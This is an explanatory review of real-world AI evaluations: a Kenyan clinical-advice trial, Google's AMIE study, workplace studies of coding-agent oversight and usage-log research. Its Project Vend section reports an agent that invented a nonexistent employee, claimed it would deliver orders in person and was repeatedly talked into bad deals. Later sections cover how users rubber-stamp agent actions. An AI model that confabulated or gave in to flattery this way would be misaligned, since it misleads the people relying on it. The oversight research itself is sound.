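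Research assistants who did not know the assignments phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided which reported events counted as treatment failure. The definition included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

The same six physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. This supports the earlier finding, with different judges and an analysis that OpenAI took no part in, but these physicians, like the earlier judges, were working from the notes.

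Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it, but after adjustment for differences among clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, including no effect.

The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the two groups were unevenly distributed across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics were sicker, the raw comparison would partly reflect where people went for treatment. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports the adjusted estimate, a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was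 not statistically significant. A reader could easily miss that, in the raw results, slightly more patients in the AI group had a treatment failure.

The trial was large enough to detect only a very large benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Few medical interventions halve a whole clinic's failure rate, and one that prevented a fifth of failures would still be worth having. The trial's central estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, so if the central estimate were correct, preventing one failure would cost about $8 in model fees. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. At this trial's pace, enrolling that many would take more than three years.

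Missing patients and possible carry-over from the earlier study add to the uncertainty. The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group, which could affect the result because the groups differed by only eight failures. In the earlier study, clinicians with AI Consult gradually learned to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. If some of them were in the trial's control group, their patients may have benefited from the tool even though it was switched off.

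### From accurate advice to healthier patients

For AI Consult to help a patient, the model has to give good advice, the clinician has to act on it, and the action has to affect the patient's recovery. The Kenyan research includes a measurement at each stage.

| Stage | What researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on written cases | Answers to 507 Kenyan case descriptions | Five models outscored local clinicians in 9 of 11 areas |
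| Advice in real visits | 1,000 outputs with red alerts from the trial | 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate; 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate |
| Clinicians' response | The same 1,000 outputs | Followed fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57%, not at all in 23% |
| Recorded decisions | Notes from 2,000 visits | Better diagnoses and treatment plans with the tool |
| Recovery | 9,347 patients | No significant difference in treatment failure |

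The first row comes from *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, in which physicians rated answers from clinicians and five models without knowing the source of each. Clinicians averaged 2.86 out of 5 for agreement with guidelines, and the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. GPT-4o was not among the models tested, so the row shows what language models can do with Kenyan cases, not how AI Consult would have scored. Someone who knew only these results might expect patients to do much better with AI support.

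Much of the potential benefit was lost in how clinicians responded to the alerts. The trial's physician panel judged the clinicians' decision to follow or disregard the advice justified in only 28% of the 1,000 cases. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its results may be closer to what an ordinary clinic would get than the results from Penda's period of intensive coaching.

Even a correct decision may not lead to treatment. Across both groups in the trial, 285 adults received a new diagnosis of high blood pressure, and only 59 of them started treatment. The tool improved the ratings of clinicians' decisions but not most of the specific actions that the researchers counted. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever when they had the tool and 79% when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many patients in primary care also recover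 whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, a co-author quoted in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, gives this as a reason why even meaningful improvements in clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

Health researchers distinguish process measures, which record what clinicians did, from outcome measures, which record what happened to patients. Process measures can detect a difference with far fewer patients, because every visit involved a decision but only about one in fifty ended in treatment failure. Their weakness is that researchers must assume better decisions lead to better health.

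Outcome measures can mislead as well. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought further care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who received an inappropriate one. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinic could reduce how many patients go elsewhere by prescribing unnecessary antibiotics. A two-week follow-up can also miss important benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a baby with what looked like a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. Finding it early might matter a great deal to that child without affecting whether his cold cleared up in 14 days, although one case is not enough to tell how often this happens.

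The evidence that AI Consult improves recorded decisions is fairly strong, but whether it improves patients' health is unknown. Because the tool is cheap, better decisions may be reason enough for Penda to keep it, provided someone keeps checking for harmful advice.

### Google's AMIE in a Boston clinic

Unlike AI Consult, which advises clinicians, Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) talks to patients directly. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient described the problem to AMIE in a text chat. AMIE asked follow-up questions, summarised what it had understood so that the patient could correct it, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with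 the doctor. Such structured questioning is meant to draw out key symptoms, which participants in the Oxford trial often left out. The doctor received the transcript and a summary.

A physician watched every AMIE chat live and could stop it for any of four reasons, such as a risk of clinical harm or a request from the patient. No physician had to stop a chat, though 100 supervised chats are too few to rule out rare harms. The supervisors spoke up three times, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care. The study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone clinic staff had judged to need emergency care, so it did not test AMIE on some of the most dangerous cases.

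Eight weeks later, three physicians used the medical records to establish a final diagnosis for the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the treating doctors had been sent AMIE's list, which could have influenced their diagnoses, and because no test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases.

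Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with the doctors' without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of examining the patient, reading the medical record and receiving AMIE's transcript. In earlier simulations with actors as patients, AMIE had done better than doctors, but those doctors could communicate only by text. Real patients also trusted AMIE less than the actors had, and fewer than half felt it would keep their information confidential.

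Doctors at the clinic reported in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned that they had had no chance to read AMIE's material before the visit. When they had read it, they found it helpful 75% of the time. Every patient used AMIE, so the study had no comparison group and cannot show whether the chats improved care. As a feasibility study, it gives reasonable evidence that a clinic can run such a system under close supervision.

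### Are field trials too slow?

Halfway through the AMIE study, replies became so slow that the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected minimal loss of quality and pooled the results from both models. The Penda trial used GPT-4o throughout, but newer models had surpassed it by the time the results appeared. Critics can reasonably question the value of field trial results for a model that developers have already replaced.

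Fieldwork caused only part of the delay. Enrolment at Penda took 12 weeks and ended in July 2025. The journal received the paper that December and accepted it the following June, so releasing the results before peer review would have made them available months earlier. A trial large enough to detect a modest benefit, however, might take so long that several generations of models would be replaced before it ended.

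Some findings will still apply when newer models replace GPT-4o because they concern the clinics. Clinicians will still need to receive alerts before they have explained the plan to the patient, and colleagues may still need to persuade them to read the alerts. Most patients will still have illnesses that clear up by themselves. Researchers can also use the 2% failure rate to calculate how many patients the next trial needs, which they could not have done from a benchmark.

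The measurements of the advice itself do not apply to a new model, which may make fewer harmful suggestions or different ones. With the same prompt, it may also produce many more red alerts or hardly any. Response times can change too, and Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice is useless once the patient has left. The trial's estimate of the effect on patients is specific to GPT-4o, these clinics and the way clinicians used the tool in 2025. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" for this reason.

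OpenAI drew a bolder conclusion from the 2025 study, that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor." It had an interest in saying so, but the evidence partly supports it, since clinicians often disregarded advice that physicians considered good. Still, the quality of the model affects whether clinicians pay attention to it. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time. If a better model gave fewer unhelpful ones, clinicians might pay more attention to the rest. A successor could therefore both give better advice and have more of it heeded, and researchers cannot work out the combined effect from the old trial.

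Penda's software works with any model and can run one silently on real visits, as it did in 2025 for the clinicians without the tool. Physicians could then check a new model's alerts for errors before any clinician sees them. But a silent test cannot show how clinicians will react to the alerts, and Penda learned much of what it knows about their reactions by watching them work.

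## Observation and interviews in the workplace

Ethnography is a more systematic version of what Penda's staff did when they sat in with clinicians. Ethnographers observe people first-hand over an extended period as they go about their ordinary activities, and usually interview them too. They rarely have a control group and cannot estimate how much an AI system helps, but they can find out what people do with it and often why.

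A full ethnography takes months or years, but most researchers who study users of AI agents apply its techniques for a much shorter time, sometimes less than an hour per person.

### How researchers study a workplace

Researchers need permission from someone in charge to enter a workplace, and the employees have to agree to take part. Access also affects who ends up in the study. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) wanted to interview experienced users of coding agents, but confidentiality agreements and competition between companies made many developers reluctant. As a result, 12 of the 17 participants worked for Microsoft, which also employed the three researchers.

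The researcher watches people work and writes field notes about who did what, in what order, and what went wrong. Good notes separate what she saw from what she thinks it means, so that she can change her interpretation later without losing the evidence. When the work happens on a screen, researchers often ask people to think aloud, because watching someone read code in silence reveals very little.

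Interviews help explain what the researcher saw. Most are semi-structured, meaning the interviewer has a list of topics but follows up on whatever the person brings up. People often describe their habits inaccurately, so it helps to ask for a recent example or a demonstration. In *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management each gave a 90-minute interview at their workplace and showed how they used an AI system there.

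The researchers then code their notes and transcripts, which means labelling passages by topic. Lee and her co-authors wrote definitions for 102 codes. For example, when a worker described using trial and error to change a system's decision, the team coded the passage as a need for explanation. A second person coded part of the material to test whether the definitions were clear. The team then grouped the codes into broader themes, such as having to explain a decision to a customer, and compared them across the three kinds of work.

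Researchers also need to look for cases that contradict their themes, or they may only collect anecdotes that support a first impression. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched eight developers supervise coding agents and drew up a model of the stages involved. They then compared the model with how each of 11 more developers worked and revised it when it did not fit, removing one stage and adding a loop. They stopped when later sessions produced no new stages or loops.

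Their procedure had a weakness, however. Before the developers drew diagrams of their own work, the researchers showed them an established five-stage model of how people supervise machines such as autopilots. The researchers said that nobody had to follow the model, but people who have just seen a diagram with stages and loops are likely to draw one.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches the damage early. Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but the country had only 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google Health had developed a system that detected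 signs of the eye disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle return a result within ten minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses used a deep learning system in 11 clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). They visited regularly over eight months to watch screenings and interview the nurses (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Other researchers were measuring the system's accuracy at the same time.

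The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its designers had set it to refuse any photograph below a certain quality, and the nurses were often working quickly in poor light. Under the study's rules, patients with unusable images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses believed the rejected images showed healthy eyes and spent time retaking or editing them. The internet connection also caused delays. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

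Much of the harm to patients came from the rule that sent everyone with a rejected image to another clinic. After watching the screenings, the team changed the rule so that an eye specialist would first look at the rejected image and the patient's records. This avoided some unnecessary journeys without changing the model. Later accounts mostly treat the problem as a failure of the model. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020), for instance, attributes the rejections to training on high-quality laboratory images. That is part of the explanation, but refusing a blurred photograph may be the right decision, since a nurse's impression that an eye looked healthy was not a diagnosis and blur can hide disease.

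An accuracy score would not have led anyone to that rule. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports 94.7% accuracy for vision-threatening disease in Thailand's national screening programme. It also reports that 31.5% of the 7,651 patients were referred, but this figure combines patients with signs of disease and those with poor eyesight or unusable images. A clinic manager could not tell from either number how many patients lost a day's work because a photograph was too dark.

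The interviews also suggested a possible benefit unrelated to speed. Nurses told Beede and colleagues that doctors often dismissed their readings of the images. "They don't believe us," one said. Several hoped that the system's results would back them up, but the interviews cannot show whether doctors started to believe them.

### Supervising coding agents

Coding benchmarks typically give an agent a task and run tests on the code it produces, without involving the developer who would normally plan the task, correct the agent and check the result. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers use agents on their own projects. Each session had 45 minutes of observation over a video call and a 30-minute interview. The team also surveyed 99 other developers.

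The developers in the study kept much tighter control than in "vibe coding", a practice some enthusiasts were promoting in which a developer trusts the agent and does not carefully review its code. Two of them had plans of about 70 steps, drafted or polished with an agent's help, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at once. Nine developers, all working in their own field, carefully reviewed every change. Another used the agent mainly to explain an unfamiliar program and wrote the code himself. He was annoyed when the agent altered a file he was editing.

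The paper's title slightly overstates this result. Three developers working outside their field did not necessarily read the agent's code. They watched how the program behaved, questioned the agent's decisions and, in two cases, refused to let it install extra software. They were supervising the agent, but they could have missed a fault that did not affect the program's visible behaviour.

Dhanorkar and her co-authors asked their 17 participants how they oversaw agents in practice. The question has legal importance because the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. From the answers, they identified four kinds of work:

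- Before handing over a task, developers set permissions and write standing instructions, such as a list of things the agent must never delete.
- They plan the task with the agent and break it into small pieces that they can test separately.
- While the agent is running, they may watch what it does and stop it if it goes wrong.
- Afterwards, they review the code, correct it or ask the agent to try again.

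The participants rarely watched an agent run, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. They talked most about reviewing the finished code, which was hard because they had not written it. One developer had trouble with a change as small as a font size. Asking the agent to fix a mistake gave them more to read, because the agent might also have changed other parts of the program. Many therefore took shortcuts, by assuming that the agent had followed its plan or by accepting passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

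A benchmark's pass rate doesn't measure this work, although the work partly determines whether an agent saves any time. Developers who take the shortcut of treating passing tests as proof that code is correct will also miss the same faults as a benchmark that scores code with tests.

The two studies seem to disagree about live monitoring. In Huang and colleagues' observations, several developers followed the agent's reasoning as it worked, while Dhanorkar and colleagues heard that people seldom did. The presence of an observer might explain the difference, since a developer who is sharing a screen and thinking aloud cannot easily do something else while the agent runs. Better models probably do not explain it, because both teams collected their data between July and October 2025. The model that Park and colleagues developed has separate Monitor and Wait stages, which suggests that developers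 watch only part of the time.

Surveys can measure how common such habits are once researchers know what to ask. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how carefully they checked an agent's code and its requests to take actions, such as running a command or reading a file. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This gap is serious because a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who firmly control the code can therefore have much less control over what the agent does.

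These findings depend on what agents could do at the time. One developer told Huang and colleagues that tasks that had to be split up a few months earlier no longer needed to be. The habit of allowing agents only a few steps at a time may therefore fade, and reviewing unfamiliar code may become harder as agents produce more of it.

### Answering for a decision the software made

Lee and her co-authors found that workers sometimes had to answer for decisions they had not made. The clearest examples came from five bank employees whose customers asked them to explain why software had approved or refused a loan. One employee recalled that the software had approved one person and refused another in a very similar situation, and the employee could only apologise. Other employees wanted to know what a customer could change to get a different result, but the system did not provide this information.

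Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought these circumstances should count in the customer's favour, but the system gave them little opportunity to add the information or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry: a worker remains accountable for an outcome after the power to decide it has moved to the AI system. The doctors they interviewed, however, could still reject the software's suggestion.

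Even if tests showed that the software predicted unpaid loans almost perfectly, the bank's employees would still have nothing useful to tell a customer it had refused. A description of the process might list the employees as a human safeguard because they stand between the software and the customer, although they could do little to change its decisions.

The evidence has limits. All the workers who had to explain a system's decisions to customers were in finance, so the problem may come partly from how banks operate. Lee and colleagues did not interview customers, the managers who chose the software, or its designers. Although the paper was published in 2026, the interviews took place in 2024 or earlier, since a paper on another part of the same sessions came out in 2024. The systems included loan, scheduling and diagnostic software, and few resembled today's language-model agents. But the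 problem depends on who decides and who has to explain, so it could easily arise with newer agents too.

### Watching an agent run a shop

Researchers can also observe an agent itself for several weeks. In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, the company let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, helped set up the shop and did the physical work. The agent chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, most of whom were Anthropic employees.

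The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and it did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. Customers persuaded it to give discounts. It announced a plan to end them, but within days it was offering them again.

The oddest behaviour began on 31 March, when the agent referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When Anthropic employees questioned this, it tried to contact the company's security staff. It eventually explained the episode as an April Fools' joke, though nobody had planned one, and went back to running the shop. Anthropic did not know what started the episode or how the agent recovered.

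An earlier simulation had given some warning of such behaviour. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs had already built, a model runs a simulated vending business and is scored on its final wealth, and some of those runs also went badly off course. The final score alone would not show whether an agent had bought the wrong stock or believed it could wear a blazer, so someone had to read what it had written. The office shop also had real customers, who discovered how easily they could talk the agent into a bad deal.

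Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. It had switched to newer models, given the agent better tools and added another agent as its manager. The shop largely stopped losing money, and Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures such as checking costs before quoting a price. But the agents were still too eager to please. They were ready to agree to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

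The models, tools and procedures changed between the two phases, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. The customers were also unusual, since many worked for the agent's developer and enjoyed trying to trick it. Project Vend is good evidence that, over several weeks, an agent can gradually stop following its own decisions and behave strangely, but a single shop cannot show how often this would happen elsewhere.

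### What observation and interviews can detect

Studies like these are most useful for finding five kinds of problem that a benchmark would probably miss.

- Unrecorded labour is work that people do to get a useful result from a system, without anyone counting it. One developer told Huang and colleagues about trying perhaps 30 times to get an animated web banner from an agent, without success. Another told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he was constantly improving a file of instructions for his agent.
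- Workarounds are ways of avoiding what the system or its owner wants. A worker at a chain told Lee and colleagues that the crew followed the scheduling software for a while after an inspector complained, then returned to their own arrangements. The software's planned schedule would not reveal this.
- Responsibility can shift without any change in job titles. A recruiting director said that the AI's recommendation had become the starting point for decisions, and that anyone who disagreed had to justify it to the team. The director could still overrule the system, but doing so had become harder.
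- People have reasons for not using a system, and usage logs from agents cannot record the reasons of someone who never opens one. In a case study of a software company, Verì (2026), in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, reports that some employees did not trust AI output or did not know whether they could enter sensitive information.
- Some problems are ones that nobody had thought to measure. The worker at the chain missed talking to managers and colleagues, which happened much less once software assigned the work. An evaluator who measured only staffing costs would have no reason to ask about this.

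Interviewees' accounts can conflict, and the conflict may be informative. A supply chain analyst complained to Lee and colleagues that workers who ignored the software disrupted everyone else's work. A crew member said that he and his colleagues went back to doing what they wanted because they did not really like the system. An evaluator might recommend stricter enforcement after interviewing only managers, or abandoning the software after interviewing only the crew.

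### Few cases, an observer and one interpretation

A small study can establish that a problem exists, because one well-documented case is enough. Critics of this research often point out that a dozen people cannot represent a profession, so such a study cannot measure how common a problem is, and it can also miss a problem entirely. The bank employees' accounts also show how the problem arises, so another bank can check whether its own staff have the same difficulty.

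Researchers often defend a small sample by saying that the last few participants added nothing new, which is reassuring only if the participants differ from one another. Huang and colleagues found 12 of their 13 developers through their own networks, and 12 were men. Their survey reached more people, but they recruited from GitHub projects related to AI, and only 249 of the 4,141 people they contacted replied. The respondents rated their enjoyment of agents at 5.1 out of 6, which is weak evidence of how developers in general feel. Their complaints are more convincing because they came from people who liked the tools. For example, 17 respondents considered agents unsuitable for working with existing or older code, while only three considered them suitable.

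The observer may also change what people do. Developers probably check code more carefully when a researcher is recording them, so the careful reviewing that Huang and colleagues saw may be close to those developers' best. Long studies reduce this problem because people who see the same researcher every few weeks tend to return to their usual habits. People observed for a single 45-minute session don't have time to get used to the researcher, but the visits to the Thai clinics continued for eight months.

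Anonymous surveys don't need an observer present, but they make it harder to know who is answering than watching a nurse at work does. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203, after removing incomplete, duplicate, suspiciously fast and otherwise doubtful ones. Five submissions contained text identifying the respondent as a bot or language model, and one excluded answer began "A strong survey response would be:".

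Interpretation is harder to defend, because two careful people can read the same transcript and reach different conclusions. In the oversight study, one author saw the developers' shortcuts as risky and another saw them as a way of coping. They went back to the reasons the developers had given in the interviews and agreed to describe the shortcuts as imperfect but necessary. The interviews are good evidence of what the developers were trying to do, but they cannot establish that the shortcuts were necessary, let alone safe. Someone would have to examine the code to find out.

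Interview questions can also shape the findings. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's work, then reported kinds of oversight that largely follow that order. They acknowledge this and call their categories a useful way to organise the material. Other common safeguards are having a second person code the data, showing participants the findings, and keeping records that let outsiders trace each conclusion back to the notes.

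Verì acknowledges that the case study had none of these safeguards. It covers 98 interview records from 11 teams and one further employee, collected between July and September 2026. A single staff member conducted all the interviews in video calls of 10 to 30 minutes, made no recordings, and sometimes paraphrased or condensed answers while typing them. Nobody else coded the notes, participants did not check them, and the surviving material contains no record of a search for contradictory cases. Verì therefore uses the notes only as illustrations and draws no conclusions from them about how common any concern was.

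The case study's main numbers come from fixed questions, which also have problems. Of 65 employees who answered a question about the company's AI policy, 41 knew of no policy, 18 were unclear about its details, and six chose "Yes, and follows it". There was no option for someone who knew the policy but ignored it, and such an employee, talking to a colleague, might well have claimed to be unclear about the details. The answers therefore do not reliably measure how many people broke the rules, and Verì does not use them that way. They still give the company a good reason to check whether it has a clear policy and whether its staff have seen it.

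Some questions need evidence other than interviews. One of the company's questionnaires asked whether AI carried out actions and whether a person had to approve them. Four of the ten people who answered were unsure. More interviews with them would not help much, but the agents' logs might record what the agents did and whether anyone approved it.

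## Usage logs from deployed agents

Most software keeps a log, a running record of what it did and when. An agent's log typically contains the user's instructions, the agent's replies and every tool call, meaning each use of a tool. Researchers can therefore use logs to answer some questions that employees cannot, and to study far more work than they could watch in person. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that evaluators need logs even to interpret benchmarks, because only the log shows how an agent achieved its score.

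Usage logs often contain sensitive information. *Soei* (2026), which describes a record-keeping system for coding agents, reports strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of 45 agent sessions. Of the 1,326 affected records, only 44 were prompts from people, and the rest were the agents' own messages and commands.

### Studying conversations that nobody reads

A provider can have a model do the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built for this purpose. It works in four steps:

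1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software turns the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then groups the answers whose numbers are similar.
3. The tool discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a final automated check removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

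Analysts see the titles, summaries and counts, but not the conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, the tool recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. The audit doesn't mathematically guarantee privacy, which is hard to do for free text. Anthropic later renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and had privacy researchers at Imperial College London attack a set of its published results for two weeks. The researchers identified no users but linked one group to a particular open-source project.

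Analysts can find patterns in usage logs that they did not know to look for. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic found and banned a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, a pattern not visible in any single conversation.

However, discarding small groups may remove exactly the uses a safety evaluator needs to know about. If only three customers let an agent do something dangerous, their use will probably not appear in the results.

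### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sets of logs to study how independently agents work. One set came from Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, where Anthropic could follow a session from start to finish. But Claude Code is a single product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software work. The other set came from the public API, through which other companies' programs send requests to Claude. The API logs covered thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic could not reliably link requests into sessions, so it had to examine each tool call in isolation.

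The study measured how long turns lasted in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

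Two other sources give comparable figures. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and reports turn lengths for the sessions that used Claude Code. *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch) reports data that Jellyfish, a software analytics company, collected on its customers' use of Claude Code.

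| Source of logs | Median | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes at its peak |
| Baumann and colleagues | 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| jellyfishresearch | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

All three show that most turns are short and a few are very long. The Jellyfish median shows little more than this, because one minute is the shortest time its method can record.

Anthropic found that its longest turns had lengthened smoothly across model releases. It inferred that better models were not the only cause, and suggested that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. The Jellyfish data are less smooth, with the 99.9th percentile for Claude Opus 4.7 climbing above 150 minutes after its release before settling near 90. Such extreme turns are rare, so the jump may be partly noise, but it weakens the argument that new models make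 little difference.

A long turn may also contain very little work. One agent in the Jellyfish logs ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, which is one reason Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy.

For the API, Claude scored 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that nothing bad would follow from a mistake, and 10 meant that substantial harm could. The study then averaged the scores within groups of similar actions, including these:

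| Group of similar actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding hidden code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Most actions were low-risk, and nearly half were in software engineering. Claude judged that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, that 73% had a person involved in some way, and that 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions in the sample, were irreversible. The risk scores are rough. Trading cryptocurrency scored only half a point higher than sending meeting reminders, which seems too small a difference given the money at stake. Anthropic advises using the scores to compare actions, not as measurements in their own right.

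### Approving less and interrupting more

At the time of the study, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, did so in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so in over 40%. From these figures alone, an evaluator would probably conclude that people stop supervising the agent as they get used to it.

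Interruption rates complicate that conclusion. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. If experienced users had stopped paying attention, they should have interrupted less. Anthropic attributes the difference to a change in how users supervise. New users who check every action in advance can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

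*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. On this scale, experienced Claude Code users were moving from approver towards observer, a shift that can happen without any change to the model.

Interruptions are weak evidence of good supervision. When Claude classified the reasons for them, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user had received enough help. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. A log cannot show whether they were watching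 during those turns.

Manual approval may not have been much of a safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but a rate that high suggests that some people approve out of habit. If so, switching to automatic approval gives up less oversight than it appears to.

*Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that, from 14 August 2026, several paid plans would start in a mode that has fewer approval requests but keeps security checks. A rise in automatic approval after that date may show only that people keep default settings.

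Users make many of their corrections after an agent's turn has ended, so a count of interruptions misses them. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5% of turns, but corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts. Both rates were nearly the same in sessions where the agent wrote almost all the code.

Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and presented this as a form of oversight that comes from the model. In the public logs, by contrast, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Differences in the users, the tasks or the way each team detected questions might explain the discrepancy, but nobody has shown which.

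### Why 42 minutes and five hours cannot be compared

The February study also compares its results with an estimate from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. At first sight, people seem to use only a small part of what the model can do.

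But METR's figure is the time a person would need, while the Claude Code figure is the time the agent ran. Suppose a programmer would take five hours to rewrite part of a program and an agent does it in 20 minutes. METR would count that as a five-hour task, but it would appear in Claude Code's log as a 20-minute turn, even though the user handed over the whole job. Also, in METR's tests, no users interrupt the agent and its actions have no real consequences.

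Anthropic explains all of this and says in a footnote that it does not attempt to reason across the two measures. But in the main text it concludes that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The comparison cannot support that conclusion. Baumann and colleagues make a similar comparison with newer figures, setting their 55-minute turns against a METR estimate of 12 hours.

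Anthropic has somewhat better evidence from its own staff. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff intervened less and still got good results, but the models and the product were improving too, so this doesn't show that they could have done so earlier.

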